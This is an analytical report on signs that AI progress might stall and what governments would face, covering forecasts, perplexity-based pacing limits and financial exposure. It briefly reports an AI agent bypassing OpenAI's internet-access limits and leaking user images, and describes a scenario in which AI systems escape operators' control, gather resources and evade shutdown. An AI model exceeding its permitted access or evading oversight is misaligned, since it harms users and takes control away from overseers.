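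By August the group had become less confident in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace software engineers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's own contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version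 of their model.

They support the new date with several methods, most of which give 2027 and one of which gives mid-2028. Because the methods draw heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One method keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate. It gives a median of February 2027, but the model had just made a large error that they had not yet explained.

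Patel and Erdil drew different conclusions from much the same evidence that month. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In the November debate that Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

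### The forecasters' record

No one has a record of successful AGI forecasts, because none can be confirmed until AGI arrives. Some have failed because the predicted date passed without AGI, but this does not show whose remaining forecasts to trust. Forecasters' predictions about the next year or two offer a partial check on their judgment.

The progress predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario at first looked too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. In November the group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group was grading its own work, but it published the unfavourable results too.

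Other forecasts for 2026 underestimated the pace of progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By March, she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The time horizon of a working week reported in November is already about 40 hours. Forecasters were further off on the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved about nine years earlier than they expected.

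The errors of 2026 were mostly underestimates of AI progress, but the errors in *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 were overestimates, so it would be a mistake to correct every forecast in the same direction. Almost all these checks come from a period of rapid growth, so they show how well forecasters judged the speed of a continuing trend but offer almost no evidence of whether forecasters could predict its end.

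The size of recent revisions also suggests that these forecasts are unstable. In January 2026, Lifland thought AGI was as likely to arrive before the start of 2035 as after it. Ten months later, Lifland's group gave a 35–65% chance of a comparable milestone before 2028. The evidence had changed a great deal, so the revision may be justified. But if ten months of results can move a careful forecast by about seven years, a year of disappointing results could move it a long way back.

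The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The panel repeatedly answers questions about AGI and also predicts near-term results on METR's benchmark. Comparing those near-term predictions with the actual results will show which groups judge the pace of AI well, years before anyone can check their predicted dates for AGI.

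## Early signs that would tell a stall from continued progress

Governments cannot tell from trends and forecasts whether AI is about to stall, so they have to watch for signs and revise their expectations. Some signs could appear before AI visibly stops improving, and others only years afterwards.

### What makes a sign useful

A sign is useful if it is likely in one future and unlikely in the other. Press reports that AI has hit a wall fail this test, because they came out in 2022 and 2024, when progress was about to speed up. A sign must also come early enough to act on. Weak productivity growth over five years might be good evidence of a stall, but it would come too late to guide next year's budget for testing AI models.

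Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should change a belief. Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the chance of a stall at 30%, and that a sign appears in 60% of stall futures and 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 futures, 300 are stalls, and 180 of those show the sign. Of the other 700, 105 show it. If the sign appears, the chance of a stall is 180 out of 285, or 63%. If it doesn't appear, the chance falls to 17%.

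The same calculation is shorter in odds. A 30% chance of a stall is odds of 3 to 7. The sign is four times as likely in a stall as under continued progress, so the odds become 12 to 7, which is again 63%.

A second sign with the same rates would raise the chance of a stall to 87%, but only if it were independent of the first both in futures with a stall and in futures without one. Many signs are not independent because they share a cause. If companies order fewer chips, they will probably also build fewer data centres, because one budget pays for both. If construction always fell after orders did, the second fall would add no information, and the chance should stay at 63%. If instead, once orders have fallen, construction falls in 80% of stall futures and 60% of the others, the odds rise by only a third, and the chance goes from 63% to 70%.

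Nobody can measure these rates for AI, which has had only two winters. The arithmetic is still useful because, to do it, officials must state how often they would expect to see a sign if there were no stall.

### What to watch

Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose five areas to monitor, each of which bears on a dispute about where AI is heading.

| Area | What to monitor | Position in early 2026 | Question it bears on |
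|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones | Can current methods produce general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks AI does, and its part in new ideas | Large reported gains in productivity, with people still choosing directions | Could AI speed up its own development? |
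| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | How long does capability take to change the economy? |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Runs costing $100 million to $1 billion | Does scaling bring diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Has a security risk become practical? |

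Sarma and colleagues warn against using these indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, and recommend comparing several imperfect signals instead. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum of about 80 people in Washington in September 2025. Participants there also wanted better signposts than academic tests, and preferred practical thresholds such as whether AI can automate research or work alone for long periods. Such thresholds suit security policy because they describe what AI can do in the world. They would give less warning of a stall, since funding for development could run out well before anyone noticed that AI had stopped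 crossing new thresholds.

The next table puts the signs in the order in which they would probably appear.

| Sign | Stall | Slowdown | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and chip orders | Buyers cancel or postpone orders for several quarters | Spending levels off or grows slowly | Orders and AI revenue both grow faster |
| Returns to larger training runs | Bigger runs bring almost no gain | Each gain costs more than the last trend implied | Models improve faster for the same compute |
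| Fresh and private tests | New models score about the same as old ones | Scores rise more slowly on each new test | Models master new tests sooner than earlier ones |
| AI's share of AI research | The share levels off, or rises while models stop improving | More automation only partly offsets harder research | The share and the pace of improvement rise together |
| Messy work | AI can do no more than it could a year or two earlier | AI takes on harder jobs, but more slowly | AI takes on much longer and harder jobs each year |
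| Productivity and growth | Gains from existing AI eventually fade | Gains are modest and gradual | Growth leaves its historical range and keeps rising |

### Investment and chip orders

The first sign of a stall should be slower growth in spending, because companies decide years ahead how much computing power to buy. The latest figures show no sign of this. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still increasing their spending on compute several-fold a year.

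Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute and capital investment as high, of scaling laws as medium, and of forecasts of economic impact as low. These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. Investors can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, so a fall in spending need not mean that research is stalling.

Total spending can also stay high for some time after progress stalls. Data centres ordered during a boom will keep opening for years, so new orders are a better early sign than new buildings. Companies would keep buying chips if customers wanted to use existing models more, even if larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. A government would therefore need to know how much of the new computing power is for research and training.

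Sarma and colleagues note that pessimistic forecasts may reduce funding and so slow development. A false report of a stall could therefore help cause one if it were widely believed.

### Returns to larger training runs

Laboratories can see whether a larger training run has paid off before they release the model. They measure how well it predicts text that it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

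N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Researchers also call this measure pre-training loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the model that produced the mathematics as if it were choosing among 2.1.

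*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.70 to 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

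The long flat stretch in log-perplexity before 2026 shows how this measure can mislead. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after the text-prediction stage. Anyone who followed only log-perplexity would have reported a stall in 2025, even though AI was winning Olympiad gold medals that year.

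The recent drop may be misleading in the other direction. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw does not claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, the scores will soon fall more slowly again. That would look like the start of a stall, but would mean only that OpenAI had finished catching up. Several more models on the steep line would count against gw's explanation.

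Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. The text comes from the company's own code, so nobody outside can repeat the measurement. Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A government would learn more by comparing each laboratory's new models with the same laboratory's earlier ones.

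### Fresh and private tests

A model may do well on a published test because its training data included the questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates while the model is taking them, and private question sets under strict access controls. Evidence of a stall would be most convincing if new models improved on none of the three.

The latest results again count against a stall. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues described models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, and by September GPT-6 Astra had solved almost all of the benchmark's hardest tier. The time horizon that METR measures was still doubling every few months in November.

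Old tests can saturate below 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

Outsiders cannot check whether the questions on private tests are sound, so a government would need its own staff to inspect them. It should also give each new test to some older models, because a lower score on a new test may mean only that the test is harder.

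### AI's share of AI research

A stall becomes less likely if AI does more of the research at AI companies and those companies' models also improve faster. Automation alone is not enough, because a company might automate more of its work during a stall simply to save money. In the latest evidence, Claude led more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

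Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions that AGI is distant if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure can't be compared directly with that threshold, because "leading" a piece of work could mean anything from planning it to doing most of the typing. A share of tasks also doesn't show whether the tasks left to humans, such as choosing research directions, still slow the rest.

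In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) names two things to watch closely in 2027, AI's share of model development and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. Laboratories have the best data on AI's share of model development, but Sarma and colleagues expect that each will hesitate to be the only one to publish, for fear of competitors and regulators. They suggest agreeing on standard measures, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals will be much less accurate.

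### Spread to messy work

Performance on ordinary work shows whether success on tests carries over to jobs with unclear goals and many interruptions. The evidence on such work is less favourable to rapid progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

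A 33-fold gap between horizons on benchmarks and in real work is about five doublings. If benchmark horizons double every four months, real-work horizons could be following the same path about 20 months behind, in which case the ratio would stay roughly constant. Naam reports that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This suggests that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests, though four months is a short period and the horizon did rise.

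Workplace figures can also understate improvement, because people hand over harder jobs as they come to trust AI. If an office gives AI two-hour tasks this year and two-day tasks next year, the success rate could stay at 80% even though the AI has become far more capable. An employer could avoid this by setting aside some typical jobs, removing confidential material and giving the same jobs to each new model.

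### Productivity and growth

Changes in the whole economy would appear last. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows 12 indicators of whether AI is causing explosive growth. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked whether information technology might one day make growth keep accelerating and concluded that this was not close to happening.

For each indicator, the Stanford team fits a trend to data that usually start in 1997 and end in 2019. It then simulates many possible values for later years, centred on the trend's level in 2010. A current value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and any other value is neutral.

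| Evidence of takeoff, June 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Computing and related equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital do not explain); growth in labour productivity; real interest rates; growth in energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

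The team sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Five of the 12 indicators counted as mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, five or more would do so by chance about 7% of the time. But they overlap. Software enters two of the five, for example, and a boom in data centres would raise both spending on computing equipment and demand for electricity, so those two indicators would add little to the investment figures.

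Both strong readings also continue trends that began long before ChatGPT, so they are less informative about recent AI. The method deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, because its simulations stay at the 2010 level. The indicators that would be hardest to explain without a major change, such as much faster growth in output and productivity, are all neutral.

Adoption lags behind capability, so a neutral reading on the tracker does not indicate a stall. The tracker could confirm an acceleration, but it would be one of the least useful early indicators of a stall.

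### How a list from 2025 has fared

In January 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman listed public signs that would suggest AGI was only a few years away. Nearly two years later, the results are mixed. Spending on data centres kept multiplying, which was one of his signs, and reasoning models continued to improve. AI also began to do work that doesn't fit into a single chat, especially in software.

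Other signs are missing or incomplete. Newman looked for more robust AI, but tests of agents over two years found their reliability had barely improved. Businesses do not yet widely trust AI with long jobs that need planning and judgement. Newman also thought rapid progress to AGI would need about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including a way for AI to learn continuously. Current models still can't learn on the job as people do.

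Newman also wanted to see a larger model that was better at almost everything, preferably by the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 was larger but disappointing, and OpenAI's large gains in pre-training came only in 2026. A government that had treated the deadline as decisive would have concluded that progress was slowing just before it sped up. The list was more useful as a set of questions to revisit than as a test with a fixed deadline.

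### Unreleased models and weak tests

The public sees AI progress only when companies release models. If a laboratory kept improving its systems for six months without releasing any, public charts would go flat. The charts could also keep rising after a laboratory's research had stalled, if it went on releasing improvements it had made earlier. OpenAI's log-perplexity data include an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2, so the best public system is not a reliable guide to the best system in existence.

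Different measures of the same models can also show different trends. OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall much faster in 2026, but two indexes of overall capability, one of them Epoch AI's, showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, better prediction of text would not always bring an equal rise in test scores. Until someone tests this hypothesis, officials should not treat either measure as the true pace of progress.

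### Deliberate restraint

Developers may also slow down on purpose, which could look like a technical limit from the outside. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was mainly to improve security and alignment (making sure the model does what people intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

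OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. The pause followed a series of security incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites TechCrunch. In one incident, an AI agent bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed longer-lasting limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and raising the limits as confidence in safety grows. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce this, and their plan gave governments no role.

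They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that better prediction is therefore the key to understanding AI's progress. Under their proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

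Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. But he sees three problems with limits that rely on this measure alone: it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies could easily manipulate it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

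The first objection is based on figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

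Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could manipulate its model's perplexity. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a competent third party oversees it, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI.

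A perplexity limit would probably slow progress rather than stall it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, the limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially because companies would put more effort into other methods once a limit was in force.

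If the limit behind such a slowdown were relaxed, or one company broke it, AI might quickly catch up with much of its earlier trend. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would have kept finding better training methods while the limit stopped laboratories from using them fully. A technical limit would not leave unused improvements like these.

To tell whether a stall comes from a technical limit or from restraint, a government needs to know what laboratories have tried. Before a large training run, a laboratory can use scaling laws to predict the model's loss. A completed run is evidence of a technical limit if the loss is much worse than predicted, or if the loss is as predicted but the model is no more useful than earlier ones. If the laboratory has the chips and money but never starts the run, the cause may be restraint. Company statements cannot settle this, because a company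 whose latest run had failed would have good reason to tell investors that it was being careful. Inspectors would need to see the original prediction, the result and the records of how the company used its chips.

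## What governments would face if AI stalled

Whatever caused a stall, governments would still have to deal with the AI that already existed. The OECD, the British government and the Centre for Future Generations have each described what such a world might look like.

| | Progress Stalls (OECD) | Slow Burn (UK) | Plateau (Centre for Future Generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress | Stops soon after 2025 | Slows after 2028 | Levels off by late 2026 |
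| Strongest work | Four-hour software tasks, some university mathematics | Nearly all coding, and other work with checkable answers | Coding, mathematics and narrow office tasks |
| Lasting weaknesses | Learning new skills, long tasks, unfamiliar real-world problems | Original ideas, open-ended work, keeping skills learnt on the job | Long workflows, basic physics, general-purpose agents |
| Money | May collapse or stay plentiful | Market correction in 2028 | Funding for very large training runs dries up |
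| Everyday use | Businesses keep building on existing models | Wide use, but with little autonomy | Small models run on phones and laptops |

By late 2026, AI had already passed much of what these scenarios describe. By November, models could complete tasks about ten times as long as Hobbs and colleagues' four-hour limit. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, AI supports scientific discoveries in 2030 but doesn't drive breakthroughs by itself. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, although people had posed it. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, investors have lost patience by now, but actual spending on AI was still growing fast in the autumn.

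The scenarios' accounts of what AI cannot do have proved more accurate. Models still learn little from doing a job and struggle with messy work. Hobbs and colleagues also describe two variants of their stall scenario. In one, AI gets better at mathematics and coding but can't link tasks together to reach a larger goal. In the other, agents monitor their own work well enough to handle simple computer tasks but lack original ideas. Today's AI has the strengths of both variants, so a planner updating the OECD scenario could start by combining them.

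### Why the effects would keep growing

Companies that can no longer sell a better model every few months have to compete in other ways. In Slow Burn they compete mainly on price. In Plateau they turn to distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and capable models eventually run on a phone without an internet connection.

How far prices would fall depends on what had stalled. Suppose a job costs $1,000 in computing today. If the cost of computation kept falling fourfold a year, as Google DeepMind's researchers assume, the same job would cost about $16 after three years. If software stopped improving but chips still improved by 30% a year, it would cost about $455. At $16, many uses that are unprofitable at $1,000 would become routine.

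Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would also catch up. In one of its faster scenarios, the Government Office for Science puts them about 18 months behind the best closed models. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 23 times as long as the best open one can. When the closed model can do a working week's task, the open one can only do tasks that take less than two hours. If closed models then stopped improving and open ones kept their pace, the gap would close in 18 months. It would take longer if the shortage of money or ideas that stopped the closed developers also slowed the open ones.

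A company can monitor how people use a closed model and withdraw access, but nobody can recall an open model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Outside researchers can also examine open models more thoroughly, which helps them find faults. But a policy of keeping dangerous abilities inside a few companies would protect the public only until open models caught up, which would happen sooner if progress at the frontier stalled.

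### Cyberattacks, persuasion and jobs

The British office's two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 out of 5 for capability but differ on security. Slow Burn scores 4 for security because AI helps defenders find and fix flaws, and new software has fewer of them. In Open Frontier, which scores 2, open-weight models let criminals and states automate attacks that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

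This risk already appears to be growing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) finds that more sophisticated agents and open-weight models are making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. In a stall, attackers' tools would at least stop improving, and defenders could work through the flaws those tools can find. Large banks would probably manage this. In the Centre for Future Generations' darker ending, small companies, retailers and local governments with unprotected systems suffer the worst damage.

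Using AI to persuade people requires even less progress. An AI agent that makes a mistake in one conversation out of ten would be a poor accountant, but it can still win over voters in the other nine. The Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios include this kind of harm even in Slow Burn, the more secure of its two slow-progress scenarios. Hostile states send AI agents to talk to voters online in large numbers, and fabricated media routinely distort major events. The scenario reflects expert judgement, not measured effects on votes. Many young people in it also depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, which would give whoever controls the companions considerable influence.

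In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues reported on a test of AI on digital tasks from 44 occupations, from industrial engineering to nursing. Expert graders rated the AI's work as equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. The tasks came with precise instructions, which real jobs often lack, so the result does not mean that AI could replace nearly half of these workers. But the test used models from 2025, and employers have only begun to reorganise work around such models.

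In Slow Burn, job losses fall mostly on junior staff who carry out other people's plans, and some firms just hire fewer of them. In Open Frontier, firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers, because cheap models are easy to adapt and businesses trust them with more autonomy. In both scenarios, displaced workers often take large pay cuts to change careers. A labour ministry could therefore face a serious problem years after the best models had stopped improving.

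### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

A long stall would strengthen the view that governments should regulate AI mainly as they regulate other powerful technologies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad group of experts who expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving one country military dominance or ending civilisation. These experts disagree about how much work AI will replace. Their concerns include unemployment, concentrated wealth, deceptive media and unclear responsibility for decisions.

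Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", draw the policy conclusion most clearly. They argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since the same text could be a marketing email or the start of a fraud. Most protection therefore has to come later, from spam filters, bank checks and well-maintained software. They call this approach resilience. They prefer it to restricting who may have powerful models because they think restriction would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies' defences.

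The same reasoning supports rules for particular sectors. A medical regulator knows the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and already has powers over hospitals, whereas a general AI regulator would have to learn medicine, aviation and banking at once. If models stayed the same for years, regulators would also have time to see how the models fail in practice and to write rules that were still relevant when they took effect.

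This is the strongest part of the case, because a stall would weaken the usual objection to slow, specialised regulation, which is that AI changes too quickly for it. A stall would not answer the objection that some harms belong to no sector. If a freely available model helps an attacker, no hospital or bank is answerable for its use. Many sectors may also rely on the same few AI providers, so one failure could reach all of them. The Bank of England is already concerned about this dependence. Sector regulators would need help from a body that monitors AI risks across the whole economy.

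### A financial correction

A stall would also hurt investors who had paid for continued growth. In its November 2026 stability report, the US Federal Reserve looked closely at data-centre financing for the first time. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures, several of which cover seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

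| Exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| The seven companies' leases that have not yet started | More than $1 trillion |
| Their purchase contracts and guarantees | More than $2 trillion |
| Debt on their balance sheets, expected by the end of 2026 | More than $800 billion |
| All outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Largest US banks' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers | Close to $1 trillion |

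These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The first two rows do not count as debt. Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Under a residual value guarantee, a company promises to cover the loss if an asset is worth less than expected. The $3 trillion in these two rows is a maximum and includes payments due years from now at their full value.

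Developers use these leases to get loans to build data centres, and bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the loans. If demand for AI fell short, the technology companies would still have to pay for capacity they did not need. The lenders would lose money if a tenant failed, or if a lease ended and nobody else wanted the building. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that selling could be worse in a downturn because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

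Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023. According to Lichtenberg, such debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives a Bank of England estimate of only about 8%, or $305 billion, but that counts only AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies, not those from chip makers or data-centre operators.

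The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks. The bank also worries about circular financing. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI laboratory that spends the money on the chip maker's own products, which would make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

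A market correction could happen even if AI meets its users' expectations. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that stronger competition could reduce AI profits and cause an abrupt market fall even if AI makes the economy more productive. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank also sees competition from cheaper models as a threat to the earnings investors expect. A stall would make this more likely by giving free models time to catch up with the best ones, which companies could then no longer charge much for. This would spread the benefits of AI but hurt the investors who funded its development.

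Estimates of the damage vary. Slow Burn describes a fairly mild correction in 2028, in which start-ups fail and credit tightens but Britain avoids a recession. In November, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described a worse case, in which falling returns and share prices could slow the economy and cause "a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). The IMF had warned in January that households would also lose wealth.

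The Bank of England notes that rising public debt leaves governments around the world less able to respond to future shocks. If AI progress stalled, a finance ministry short of revenue would look for savings, and an office that tests AI models would be easy to cut because the models were no longer improving.

### Lost trust in warnings

Politics could push in the same direction. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) describes a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. People who had urged governments to prepare for rapid progress would seem to have been wrong, and officials might then dismiss the rules those people had proposed and anything they said later. Meanwhile, companies would ask governments to drop safeguards so that progress could resume.

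Some loss of trust would be fair, but less than a failed prediction tends to cause. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another gave it 10%. If it did not arrive, someone who had trusted both equally should favour the second by 1.8 to 1. That is a modest shift, and it applies only to their views on the speed of progress. A researcher who was wrong about AGI in 2028 could still be right that open-weight models help criminals. The two claims are easily confused in public debate because the same people often make both.

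Leicht advises advocates to mention the possibility of a plateau in advance and to avoid basing their case on dates. This makes their case somewhat less urgent, since a warning with a date attracts more attention. The plateau Leicht considered possible in 2024 did not come, so the effect remains untested for modern AI. An older precedent is the British government's cuts to university AI research during the first AI winter.

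### A sudden restart

Progress could resume after governments had lost interest, and it might then be faster than before. Leicht gives two reasons, both involving resources that build up during a pause.

One is computing power. Chips would keep improving, so a new method could use far more of it than existed when progress stopped. Leicht asks readers to imagine that today's language models had appeared when computing was 100 times cheaper. At 30% improvement a year, a hundredfold gain would take almost 18 years, so a shorter pause would produce a smaller jump. In the earlier example where spending on AI chips suddenly halves, the world's stock of AI compute would still grow about 4.5-fold in five years. That is roughly one year's growth in frontier training compute at the recent pace, enough for a clear jump but not an explosion.

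The other is adoption, where the danger seems greater. When ChatGPT appeared, few organisations depended on language models, so early faults did little damage. After a long stall, AI would already be connected to companies' payments, records and customer services. Companies could switch those connections to a new, much more capable model within weeks, and its faults would affect systems that people relied on.

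Safety methods might not carry over either. If present methods had reached their limit, progress would probably restart with a different approach, and years of experience with language models might be a poor guide to it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, suggests that the present approach may be unusually safe because models learn a good deal about human values from human writing. A system that had learned mainly by winning games or controlling robots might lack that understanding.

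In the Centre for Future Generations' darker ending, a leading company makes a breakthrough in mid-2027 after a flat period, and policymakers treat it as an isolated success. Four months later, another company releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, with safeguards meant to resist tampering. Outsiders break the safeguards by December. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments hurriedly ban the open publication of large models, but copies have already spread. The sequence takes about a year. A government that had kept its testing staff could use the first four months to find out what the new system could do, instead of having to recruit new staff.

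The breakthrough might also happen outside the United States. The Government Office for Science thinks slower progress makes it more likely that China will overtake the United States, partly because China is strong in energy and manufacturing. Western governments' agreements with American laboratories, and their access to unreleased models, could then no longer cover the most advanced AI.

### What a stall would give and what it would cost

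A stall would also give researchers and legislators more time. Researchers now have a few months to study a model before its successor arrives. If the best models stayed the same for five years, researchers could learn in detail how those models work and why they misbehave, and legislators could correct rules that had failed. Forethought expects that if AI research is automated later, people will know more, there will be more safety researchers, and the pace of change will probably be slower, which would help institutions respond.

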